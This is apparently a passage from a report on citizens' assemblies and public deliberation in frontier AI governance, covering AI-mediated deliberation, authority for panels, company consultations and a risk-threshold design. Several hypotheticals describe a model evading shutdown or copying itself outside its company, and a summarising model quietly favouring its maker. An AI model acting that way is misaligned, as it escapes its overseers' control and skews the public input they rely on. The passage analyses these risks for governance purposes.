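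### Reluctance to take part

AI mediation can help only people who take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in February 2025, with a sample that matched the German population on age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks from a list of 12, such as checking facts or summarising contributions. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to humans. People were less willing to join a discussion when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. The quality ratings covered trust in the process, its fairness and whether people like them would be heard.

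The reluctance was greater among people who saw more risk in AI and smaller among those who saw more benefit. On most topics this is a nuisance, but on AI it would bias the panel on the question under discussion. Suppose 64% of the public thinks AI is developing too fast, and using an AI moderator makes those people a fifth less likely to accept an invitation. Their share of the volunteers would fall to about 59%. To correct this, organisers would have to balance the panel by attitudes to AI.

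Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people about descriptions of a process rather than their experience of one. The good ratings for Stanford's platform suggest that people may like automated moderation once they try it, although only people who had agreed to attend gave ratings. Reluctance may also have changed since early 2025, because many more people now use AI.

### When the mediator's maker is the subject

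A government might ask a panel whether AI companies should have to pause development, and use a model from one of those companies to summarise the discussion. That company would have a large financial interest in the panel's answer. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that a few private firms, mainly large AI laboratories and civic technology companies, control the systems that AI-mediated discussions rely on. For example, a company that builds frontier models developed the Habermas Machine.

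One danger is *bias in values*. A model's training affects which considerations it treats as reasonable, and the model could favour its maker even if nobody intended it to. It isn't obvious which policies this bias would support. Leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown, so a biased summary might favour rules that suit large developers over smaller rivals.

Bias in a model is also harder to average out than bias in people. If 30 human moderators each shifted their group's support for a pause by about five points in random directions, the shifts would largely cancel, leaving an overall error of about one point. If one model with a five-point bias moderated all 30 groups, it would shift them all in the same direction.

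Tessler and colleagues looked for bias by checking whether groups that saw more statements on one side moved further towards that side, and found no significant link. This comparison between groups could miss a bias that affected every group equally. The questions were about subjects such as immigration and the retirement age, where Google had much less at stake than it does in AI risk.

Another danger is *flattened disagreement*. Weinberg writes that summarising tools make people sound more united than they were and tend to lose uncommon views. In one of his hypothetical examples, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan raise concerns about a particular immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary puts them in a general category about community impact. A summary of comments on AI could similarly obscure worries about extinction by grouping them with worries about faulty chatbots under "safety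 concerns".

Persuasion is a danger even if the summary is accurate. Participants who endorsed the Habermas Machine's final statement more strongly also moved further towards the rest of their group, even though the machine doesn't converse with people as the chatbot in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment did. Whoever words that statement therefore has some influence over the views people end up holding.

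Weinberg proposes several safeguards. Independent testers would check that a tool preserves dissenting and rare views as well as human summarisers do, and public bodies would refuse to use one that failed. Participants would see how the system had categorised their contributions and could flag mistakes. Governments would pay for open-source tools and hire staff who can audit them. Researchers have tested parts of some of these safeguards, but not in discussions about the companies that made the models.

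| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Protecting minority views | The Habermas Machine gave minority positions at least their share of weight, but the test measured which side a text took and not whether its reasons survived |
| Letting participants correct drafts | In an experiment with 245 people, groups preferred revisions that used their critiques to revisions that ignored them |
| Human supervision | Stanford's platform includes it, but the Finnish trial tested the platform as a whole |
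| Telling people that AI is involved | A disclosed bot still broadened discussion, but the German survey suggests that disclosure puts some people off |

Organisers could check for bias towards a company before the panel meets. They would give the same set of written opinions to models from several developers, including one with downloadable weights, then replace the AI companies in the opinions with, say, chemical companies and repeat the test. If a model softened criticism only when the target was its maker, the organisers would know not to use it. If all the models softened criticism of AI companies, switching vendors wouldn't solve the problem.

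To check for lost views, staff can read a random sample of the original contributions and see whether the summary covers them. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of contributions express a particular concern, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 300 has about a 1 in 400 chance.

The simplest precaution is to limit what the AI does. A queue and a timer can allocate speaking turns without anyone having to judge whether AI is dangerous, and Stanford's prompts use arguments that people have already vetted. Drafting the conclusions requires judgement about what matters, so a human should write the first draft when the question concerns AI companies. A model could then look for contributions missing from the draft, and the members would decide whether to add them.

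## Should a deliberating public have authority over frontier AI?

A panel can argue well, learn the facts and write its own conclusions, and the government that convened it can still ignore the report. The case for giving a panel some authority over frontier AI rests on four premises:

1. Frontier AI imposes risks on everyone, and the choice of which risks to accept turns partly on values.
2. A random sample of people can judge such choices well if they have time and information.
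3. Their judgment can stand for the judgment of the wider public.
4. They can act quickly and independently enough to affect what happens.

If all four premises are true, the panel's judgment should carry weight in decisions. The argument depends on all four, so it fails if any one is refuted. Most objections only weaken a premise, in which case a panel might deserve some kinds of authority but not others.

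### Values or technical facts?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said recently that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) answers that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. A catastrophe would also harm people who never use his products, and they can't opt out of the risk. That is a good reason to treat the decision as a public one. Austin also writes that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade, which is harder to establish. The article reports that 63% of Americans favour a pause to put safeguards in place, but that figure doesn't measure how much risk they would accept for which benefits.

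A critic can reply that almost nobody wants a catastrophe, so the real dispute is technical. Ana and Chris are equally cautious and disagree about the two-year pause only because they expect different things of foreign developers. A vote can't settle which of them is right, or whether a model can evade shutdown. If every disagreement were like theirs, the best forecasters should decide.

But Ana and Ben agree on every probability and still vote differently. When specialists disagree as widely as they do about AI, someone also has to decide whether developers must show that a model is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous, and no experiment can determine which rule is fairer.

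*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that residents control the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks of AI in city streets and squares, while experts work within those limits. This arrangement is harder to apply to frontier AI, because a city can check whether its cameras store faces, but nobody knows how to check that a new model has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping human control. A panel would have to state its limit as something testers can observe, such as "no release of a model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown", and would need specialists to help choose the test. The first premise therefore supports public authority over goals and limits much more strongly than over technical rules.

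### Are ordinary people competent?

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions that others make incompetently. He compares voters to jurors who convict a defendant without paying attention to the evidence. His alternative is "epistocracy", in which people who know more have more political power. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels argue that party loyalty drives most voting and that voters punish leaders for events nobody could control. Their best-known example is the 1916 shark attacks in New Jersey, after which President Woodrow Wilson lost votes in beach communities. Other political scientists have disputed that finding, though the book's case doesn't depend on it alone.

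Most of this evidence is about voters. A voter is one of millions and has little reason to study, whereas a member of a 50-person panel has a fiftieth of the say, several days to think and witnesses to question. Brennan's analogy even supports the opposing view, since courts entrust serious and sometimes technical decisions to randomly chosen citizens once they have heard the evidence. Most of the deliberating groups described earlier came to reason more consistently, and several learned a lot.

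Some doubts about giving the public authority over frontier AI remain even if people deliberate first. Brennan is also sceptical about deliberation and finds much of the research on it discouraging. A criminal jury decides what happened in one past case, under a judge, and the defendant can appeal. A panel on frontier AI would face a much broader question about the future. Party loyalty could also sway participants, especially on a pause that the president opposes. Deliberative polls have narrowed party gaps on other subjects, but nobody has published one on a pause.

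Epistocracy would be awkward for AI in any case, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the Northwestern philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) gives a more general reason to reject it. She argues that scientists may ignore a view once someone has disproved it, but laws coerce people. A law's supporters, even if they are right, therefore owe a justification to everyone who must obey it, including those whose views seem wrongheaded. She then uses the same argument against randomly selected panels.

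### Lafont's objection: blind deference

Suppose a randomly selected assembly of 100 people backs the pause by 70 to 30, and Congress passes it for that reason alone. Everyone else must go along with people they did not choose. Lafont calls this *blind deference*, which means deferring to someone when you have no reason to expect their decision to match the one you would have made with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin. Voting for a politician who shares your values isn't blind deference, even if you know nothing about the policies. But the assembly contains people who share your values and people who don't, and Lafont argues that you have no more reason to identify with its majority than with its minority.

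The political theorist Jane Mansbridge suggested that deference to a body isn't blind if citizens authorise it and can withdraw their consent. Lafont replies that, by this reasoning, people who appoint a dictator would live in a democracy as long as they could later change their minds.

She also argues that it isn't enough for the panel to be probably right, because people can support the same decision for incompatible reasons. An assembly might back a pause because foreign developers are far behind, or because no benefit could justify the risk. Citizens who accept the verdict without knowing which reason prevailed can't tell whether to keep supporting the pause once those developers catch up.

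Lafont's claim about majorities is too strong. If the panel is a true random sample and splits 70 to 30, someone with no idea which side she would have joined would have had about a 70% chance of joining the majority. Lafont accepts a similar case from the philosopher Robert Goodin, in which a citizen defers to majorities because doing so will most often get her what she wants.

But most people know something about their own values, which supports Lafont's argument. Suppose 20 of the 100 members share Ben's priorities, and 16 of those 20 vote against the pause. Ben would have good reason to think he would have opposed it too. An assembly could partly answer Lafont by publishing its members' reasons and showing how people with different priorities voted. It should also publish the margin. If only 55 of 100 randomly chosen members backed the pause, there would be roughly a one-in-six chance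 that most of the public would have opposed it after the same deliberation.

Fishkin's challenge to Lafont is practical. He doubts that mass deliberation of good quality is realistic, so he thinks a panel must connect directly to decision-makers to have any effect. Lafont answers that panels can instead strengthen citizens who are already politically active. She describes three uses:

- *Contestatory:* campaigners use a panel's findings to challenge a policy. A group that wants outside testing of AI models could cite a panel that studied the question and agreed.
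- *Vigilant:* a panel gives voters the main facts and arguments before a referendum or ballot initiative.
- *Anticipatory:* a panel studies a new or uncertain issue, such as AI systems that carry out AI research, to help other citizens form a view.

In all three, other citizens still make up their own minds. Lafont worries about voters who would copy the panel instead. In one of her examples, their votes raise support for a proposal from 65% to 80%, which makes the public look far more united than it is.

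She approves of some assemblies with decision-making power, such as those that examine citizens' proposals and send the ones that survive to parliament, because the public sets the agenda and parliament still has to act.

### Speed, secrecy and capture

South Korea's reactor panel took about three months. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a warning from Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. If he is right, an assembly that first meets after the danger becomes obvious may report too late. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* replies that randomly chosen panels can reconvene quickly, but does not demonstrate this.

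A better reply is that a panel can do its slow work in advance. In January it could recommend that any company whose model evades shutdown in a test must stop training until outsiders have examined it. If the government adopted that rule, a regulator could apply it in June without reconvening the panel. The panel would still have to revisit the rule regularly, because the tests would go out of date.

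Secrecy is harder to deal with. Officials can't safely show 100 randomly chosen people how a model helps to design a pathogen, and companies will want to protect their trade secrets. Panel members can decide what should happen to such a model without seeing the instructions it gives, but they have to trust whoever tells them what it can do. Their independence is therefore limited by that of their sources.

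Random selection offers some protection against capture by organised interests. Claudia Chwalisz told the Denizen podcast that panel members don't need campaign money and can't seek re-election, which removes much of a lobbyist's influence. A company could still try to influence the briefing, the list of witnesses or the members themselves once it knew their names. Giving a panel more authority increases this risk, because few companies would spend much to sway a report that a minister can ignore, but a binding vote on a pause could be worth billions to them.

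Other critics think the focus on panels is misplaced. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post about that essay, argues that real democracy consists of struggles over power and resources. The post also criticises proposals that would let OpenAI choose whether public input binds it. This objection is strong against panels that companies run, but weaker against a panel with a legal right to an answer, because that right would itself be a source of power.

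### Landemore's three-tier consultation

Landemore accepts that in-person assemblies may be too slow. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a global consultation in three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. *A consultation through AI models.* Chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models would turn the answers into an interim draft, with results by region so that real differences remained visible.
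2. *An online deliberation.* People around the world would talk to one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and would test, correct or replace parts of the draft.
3. *Citizens' assemblies.* Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly. That assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The first tier would depend on AI companies because nobody else can reach so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies that start the process don't end up controlling it.

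The result would be a "global constitution for AI" with the same kind of authority as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies.

Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers have biases. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found some models were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. Using several models that argue with one another would leave a record for people to check, but a few companies would still control all the models.

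Landemore defends starting anyway by pointing out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the constitutions. This shows that a flawed text can improve, but not that the people it excludes should accept it in the meantime, and correcting those constitutions took generations. The comparison with the Universal Declaration has a similar problem, because the Declaration gained its influence over decades, while she argues for the first tier on the grounds that time is short. People in the first tier would also answer a chatbot rather than one another, so they wouldn't be deliberating. The tier would work better as a way to collect concerns for the later tiers than as an interim constitution.

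### An assembly as a witness

A second proposal gives citizens a narrower role. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from the fact that the heads of several AI companies say they want to slow down but don't. Landemore and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, argue that companies race because they fear one another, and that the United States and China race for the same reason. American companies use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation.

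They compare both races to a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare, which is a smaller meal but a certain one. A hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave. In an invented example with two AI companies, one company's payoffs might look like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
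| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows down, the company does better by slowing down when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means when p is more than two thirds. Neither company has to be forced, but each needs good evidence about the other. If racing while the rival slowed down paid 5 instead of 3, the company would do better by racing whatever its rival did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone can't solve it.

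Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems, which would help with verification. But evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

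The crux is whether the world really faces a stag hunt. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that thinks the lead is worth more than a shared slowdown, so a trustworthy witness wouldn't change his mind. The means of verification are also incomplete. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warn that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development deliberately.

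Even with those tools, members of an assembly would have to rely on evaluators to inspect data centres. The US government might also doubt that Chinese members could speak freely, and the Chinese government might distrust an assembly that met in the West. An assembly seems better placed to decide what pace is safe, which the companies now decide for themselves, than to certify that everyone is keeping to it.

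### Dividing the work

Xiyue's August 2026 blog post, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, avoids some of these problems by proposing that assemblies take on only the tasks that suit them.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set values and acceptable levels of risk | Assembly | The task calls for judgment about shared purposes, and there is time for it |
| Diagnose a technical incident | Specialists | It needs speed and expertise, and the details may be dangerous to share |
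| Choose an emergency response | Officials, within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand | Officials can act fast, but the public should know how far they may go |
| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | Assembly | Members can compare what officials did with agreed norms |

Suppose an assembly recommends in spring that officials be allowed to suspend a model for 14 days without a court order, as long as they publish their reasons. The government adopts the rule. In September a model copies itself to computers outside the company. Specialists work out what happened, and officials suspend the model. In January the assembly reviews whether the officials kept to the rule's limits.

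*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives a reason to take the last step seriously. It argues that democratic legitimacy depends on people having a say beforehand and also being able to respond to what those in power are doing and revoke their consent. A review that can only criticise doesn't let people revoke their consent.

Dividing the work between specialists and the assembly is sensible, but their tasks overlap. If specialists think there is a 30% chance that the model copied itself to avoid shutdown, someone has to decide whether 30% is enough to justify a suspension. That decision depends on risk tolerance even though it arises during a technical diagnosis, so the assembly should set the threshold in advance. Assembly members may also judge officials unfairly because they know how the incident ended. Organisers could reduce this bias by first showing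 members only what officials knew at the time.

### Advice, agenda-setting and binding decisions

A panel with *advisory* authority makes recommendations that decision-makers can reject. One with *agenda-setting* authority can force them to consider a question and answer it publicly, but can't dictate the answer. One with *binding* authority makes decisions that take effect without anyone else's approval.

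*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a finer scale of public involvement. At the lowest level, a panel informs whoever holds power. At the second, the panel's decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules fixed in advance. Decisions are binding at the third level, and at the fourth, events such as the planned release of a model automatically trigger a binding process. At the highest level, the public controls the decision-making system itself. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the scale is risky if a process leaves people uninformed or unrepresented, because it could commit everyone to a bad decision.

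Some proposals would give the public substantial authority over frontier AI. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to Democracy Without Borders. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council of 100 representative Americans who, after a three-month briefing, would choose three "constitutions" for AI from a pool of candidates. The council could not write its own, so if no candidate restricted AI systems that improve themselves, it couldn't choose that restriction even if its members wanted it.

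Binding authority over a question as large as a pause would require all four premises to hold almost completely, and they don't. The first is strong for questions about goals and limits. The second is supported by evidence on other subjects, but by hardly any on catastrophic AI risk. The third depends on the panel's margin and published reasons, and the fourth holds mainly for rules that a panel sets in advance. *Power to the People?* (2022) adds that matters of significant public concern, such as the coercive enforcement of law, need stronger forms of legitimacy than participation can provide. A national pause would be such a matter.

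A purely advisory role gives the panel too little power. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The administration has nevertheless rejected a slowdown, and it could ignore a panel's advice just as easily.

The partial premises best support agenda-setting authority. Congress could give a panel the right to a recorded vote on each main recommendation within, say, 90 days, and require a written explanation of every rejection. Congress would lose some time voting down a mistaken proposal, but members who opposed a sound one would have to do so in public and give reasons that voters could examine. This also answers much of Lafont's objection, since nobody would have to accept the panel's verdict just because most of its members supported it.

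For narrow questions, such as which test results a company must publish, Congress could go further and let the panel's decision take effect unless a regulator vetoed it and gave reasons. Congress could limit that power to two years and have two separate panels consider the same question. If 60% of the public would support a rule after deliberating, two random panels of 100 would both back it about 95% of the time. If the panels reached opposite conclusions, the briefings or facilitators would most likely have influenced the result, and Congress should find out how before giving either panel more power.

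## Using deliberation in AI governance consultations

*Uptake* is the traceable effect of a deliberation on a decision, including the reasons an authority gives for rejecting proposals. A panel's right to a reply has little value if officials can satisfy it with a letter that doesn't address the panel's proposals. To make uptake traceable, the authority publishes whether it has adopted, changed, postponed or rejected each proposal, and why.

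When a government rejects a panel's recommendation, its reasons have to answer the panel's argument. Suppose a panel wants outside laboratories to test new models because nobody can check the companies' own results. Saying that the government is committed to innovation doesn't answer that argument, whereas saying that no laboratory could run these tests before 2028 does, and other people can check whether it is true.

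Officials should also publish a draft of their decision before the panel meets, because a proposal can match the final policy without influencing it. If a panel makes 20 proposals and the government adopts 12, the government can advertise a 60% adoption rate. But if nine of those 12 were already in the draft, the panel got at most three of its 11 new proposals adopted, or 27%.

### The French climate convention

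In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly selected people how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030. The group, called the Citizens' Convention for Climate, met over seven weekends and delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron had promised to submit them "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly as regulations.

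President Macron rejected three of the proposals from France's Citizens' Convention on Climate almost at once, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. Others became law in a weaker form. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. The members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's treatment of their proposals and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

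An elected parliament is entitled to amend a panel's proposals, but the president's "without filter" promise had led members to expect otherwise. Nobody had agreed beforehand how to count a proposal that was adopted in a weaker form, so the government and its critics published very different totals. Landemore cites the convention as proof that the procedures for national citizens' assemblies work and that only a mandate is missing. But the convention had about as strong a promise as a president can give, which suggests that a mandate also needs rules for how the government responds to the proposals.

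### Three government consultations on AI

Most governments that consult the public on AI publish a document and invite comments rather than convening a panel. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined three such consultations: an American one on models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, a Colombian one on a national AI roadmap, and an Australian one on safe and responsible AI in general.

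| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 5 weeks, early 2024 | 9 days, early 2024 | 9 weeks, mid-2023 |
| Written comments | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 are public |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of public comments) |
| Recruitment | An official notice and speeches in Washington | The ministry's website and social media | A government website and 12 live events |
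| Published result | A report that doesn't show what the comments changed | A final roadmap with the draft's structure and content | A response that links concerns to actions |

The consultations drew roughly one comment per million people in the United States and Colombia and 19 per million in Australia. A report on "Robodebt", an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, came out during the Australian consultation and may have made people keener to comment.

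The invitations also discouraged people from commenting. The American notice had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent reported trouble finding it.

A published draft is useful because anyone can compare it with the final version, as they can with Colombia's roadmap. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. But the final roadmap appeared six days after the consultation closed, with no changes marked.

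Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia. Its government answered specific suggestions from a software company, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. It also set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards, partly in response to calls for specialised oversight. This uptake was modest, since the group ran only until September 2024. The study may make governments in general look better than they are, because it covers only countries that publish the comments they receive.

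Several of the study's eight recommendations are ways to attract more comments, such as having celebrities publicise the call. More publicity would help to find missing concerns, but respondents would still be self-selected. The advice to show how officials responded is more important. Across OECD member countries, only 32% of people think it likely that a government would adopt opinions from a public consultation, so many have little reason to take part.

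### Public input at AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on them using Polis. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, it trained a model on the public's principles instead. Landemore reports that this model gave less biased answers than the standard one in some areas.

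Anthropic's 2023 experiment showed that a company can turn public input into a working model, but its effect on the company's later decisions is hard to find. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from outside experts and the model itself. According to Landemore, the public had no part in it. The participants in the 2023 experiment didn't deliberate, since they only used Polis.

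OpenAI began a larger programme in May 2023. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants to teams that would design democratic processes for deciding how AI systems should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and report within about three months of selection. The results would not bind the company.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch et al., 2023) describes a public consultation that produced guidelines for how chatbots should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. For each topic, 200 to 300 people read about the issue, wrote answers to questions and rated one another's answers. The researchers scored each answer by its lowest level of agreement in any demographic group, so an answer with 90% support among Democrats and 30% among Republicans would score at most 30%. GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers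 into a draft. Experts revised it, more members of the public criticised it, and a final sample of about 1,000 people voted on the result.

A full run took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000, which is very cheap. Between 75% and 81% of people in the final samples supported the guidelines. However, participants rated one another's answers without holding a conversation, and the level of support doesn't measure how well they reasoned.

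OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports two lessons that apply to any AI consultation: some teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, thinks the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

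The new team's main published result concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI concedes that the model's training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so the agreement may partly reflect that training rather than the Spec.

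Where people disagreed with the Spec, researchers and software drafted changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others, rejected the rest, and published all of them. Among the company programmes, this is the clearest case of public input being adopted, but it had limits. OpenAI made every decision in an internal review and didn't ask participants whether the drafted changes reflected what they meant. It was also less willing to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially those that users and developers can't override, which include restrictions on dangerous help.

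Meta has run the largest events, beginning with a 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality that involved nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. The forums have produced detailed reports of what participants think, but outsiders would also need to know what Meta did about each finding to trace the forums' effect. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* promised public findings and open webinars for the 2025 industry-wide forum on AI agents, but didn't mention a reply from the companies.

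### Changing a product or building a more capable one

All of these programmes consulted people on how a company's products should behave, not on whether the company should train a more capable model. OpenAI limited its grants to questions about behaviour because it could test the answers by changing a model and comparing the two versions, a test nobody can run on a decision to build a dangerous system.

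Companies also risk more by following some public recommendations than others. A company can rewrite a rule on medical advice in an afternoon and change it back if users complain, but if it postpones a new model, it could lose customers, investors and its lead. If a company adopts public recommendations on chatbot behavior, that is therefore weak evidence that it would listen to the public about a pause.

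The two kinds of decision overlap. A rule about which biology questions a model should refuse is a product rule, and it also affects catastrophic misuse. But the rule gives no protection if someone steals the model and removes the safeguards, which is a reason for consultations to ask about development as well. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the most powerful systems need strong public oversight, and that its grants were meant to complement government regulation, not replace it.

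### Openings at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. They represented governments, companies and campaigns, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

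Campaigners want to add a "Citizens' Track" to these meetings. The idea builds on work by Connected by Data, the group behind the People's Panel. In 2024 it set out five options for global deliberation on AI:

- a citizens' review of each AI summit
- an independent global assembly
- local dialogues in many countries
- an online process for collecting views
- adding AI to deliberations on other subjects

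*Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) combines several of these. The Dialogue would name questions that need public deliberation, assemblies around the world would discuss them, and their findings would feed into the 2027 meeting. Citizens could question experts at the Dialogue by video. The organisers would then track how public input had shaped the discussion and report back to the people who gave it.

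Davies's white paper *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, published on the Dialogue's opening day, uses the term "docking points" for the points where such findings enter an official meeting. In the summary, Davies asks leaders to create them and funders to pay for both the local assemblies and the institutions that would link them to the UN. A docking point could be a slot on the main agenda or a chance to comment on the agenda beforehand. Either would let a panel be heard without obliging anyone to answer it, so the tracking and reporting are the more valuable part of the proposal. By September 2026, the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, according to Citizens' Track on AI.

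In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) object that no global authority can enforce what a global assembly recommends. They find it hard to identify concrete effects of an earlier global assembly on climate, whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements. They would spend the money on local, regional and European Union assemblies instead.

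The best example in Davies's submission of public input changing policy supports them. In 2025 the UK's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions of generative AI, in which more than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks. According to the submission, their views led to changes in government standards for AI in schools. Connected by Data worked on the project, so an independent check of this claim would be useful. But the department controlled the standards and had asked for the advice, and no UN meeting is in that position with frontier AI.

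A town can't regulate the training of frontier models. For the most severe risks, the useful level for consultation is a national or European regulator with legal power over the companies that sell models in its market. Global meetings could then compare what different publics decided.

### A worked design: how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose a national regulator must set a risk threshold, the highest chance of catastrophe it will accept from releasing one frontier model. It defines a catastrophe as at least 1,000 deaths within a year. Its published draft sets the threshold at one in 1,000. The regulator promises to answer every proposal within 90 days and applies the draft threshold in the meantime, so that companies gain nothing from delay.

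| Stage | Weeks | What to measure | Guide from a real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open submissions | 1–9 | Who answers, how they heard of it, how many points are new | Australia allowed nine weeks |
| Expert forecasts | 6–13 | Estimates, the reasons for them, records on short-range questions | The 2023 project on AI risk took eight weeks |
| Argument map | 10–13 | Errors in claims and links, points without a reply | Mapping the Italian forum took 160 hours |
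| Assembly and control groups | 14–20 | Knowledge, reasoning, conduct, changes of opinion | France spent more than €5 million on 150 members |
| Report and public check | 21–22 | Margins, minority reasons, wider support | Konya and colleagues' whole process took two weeks and $10,000 |
| Official reply | 23–35 | Replies with reasons, new proposals adopted | Australia took five and a half months |

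The whole process takes about eight months.

The regulator uses open submissions to collect concerns, not to count supporters. To judge whether it has heard most of them, it can estimate the chance that the next point it receives will be new. It does this by dividing the number of points that only one person made by the total number of points, counting repeats. If 500 submissions contain 1,200 points, counting repeats, and 60 of those appear only once, the chance is about 60/1,200, or 5%. The estimate covers only the kind of people who are already writing in, so the regulator should also approach groups that haven't.

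**Expert forecasts.** Specialists and skilled forecasters estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe if it passes a given test, and how long the test would delay its release. As in the 2023 project, each side summarises the other's view before disputing it. The regulator publishes both sets of estimates instead of averaging them. If 11 people on each side worked as many hours as that project's typical participants, the total would be roughly 1,200 hours, or $120,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

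Software drafts an argument map from the submissions and the experts' reasons, and staff and opposing experts correct it. The main gaps in the map become questions for the assembly's witnesses.

For the assembly, the regulator posts 15,000 invitations. If people volunteer at the rate they did for the Swiss assembly, about 375 will say yes. The regulator selects 300 of them, balanced by age, education and attitude to AI, and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. One group attends three weekends of hearings and discussion, another only reads the briefing, and the third does neither. All three groups take the same surveys at the same times, including a knowledge test and the questions for the Deliberative Reason Index. Coders score recordings of the small-group discussions for how members treat counterarguments.

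With 100 people in each group, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations has an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. In practice, the difference needed for that chance is somewhat larger, because people who talk to one another are no longer statistically independent. The regulator should also survey people who drop out.

Members need to understand what a threshold implies. If *n* models each carry a risk *r*, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

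1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

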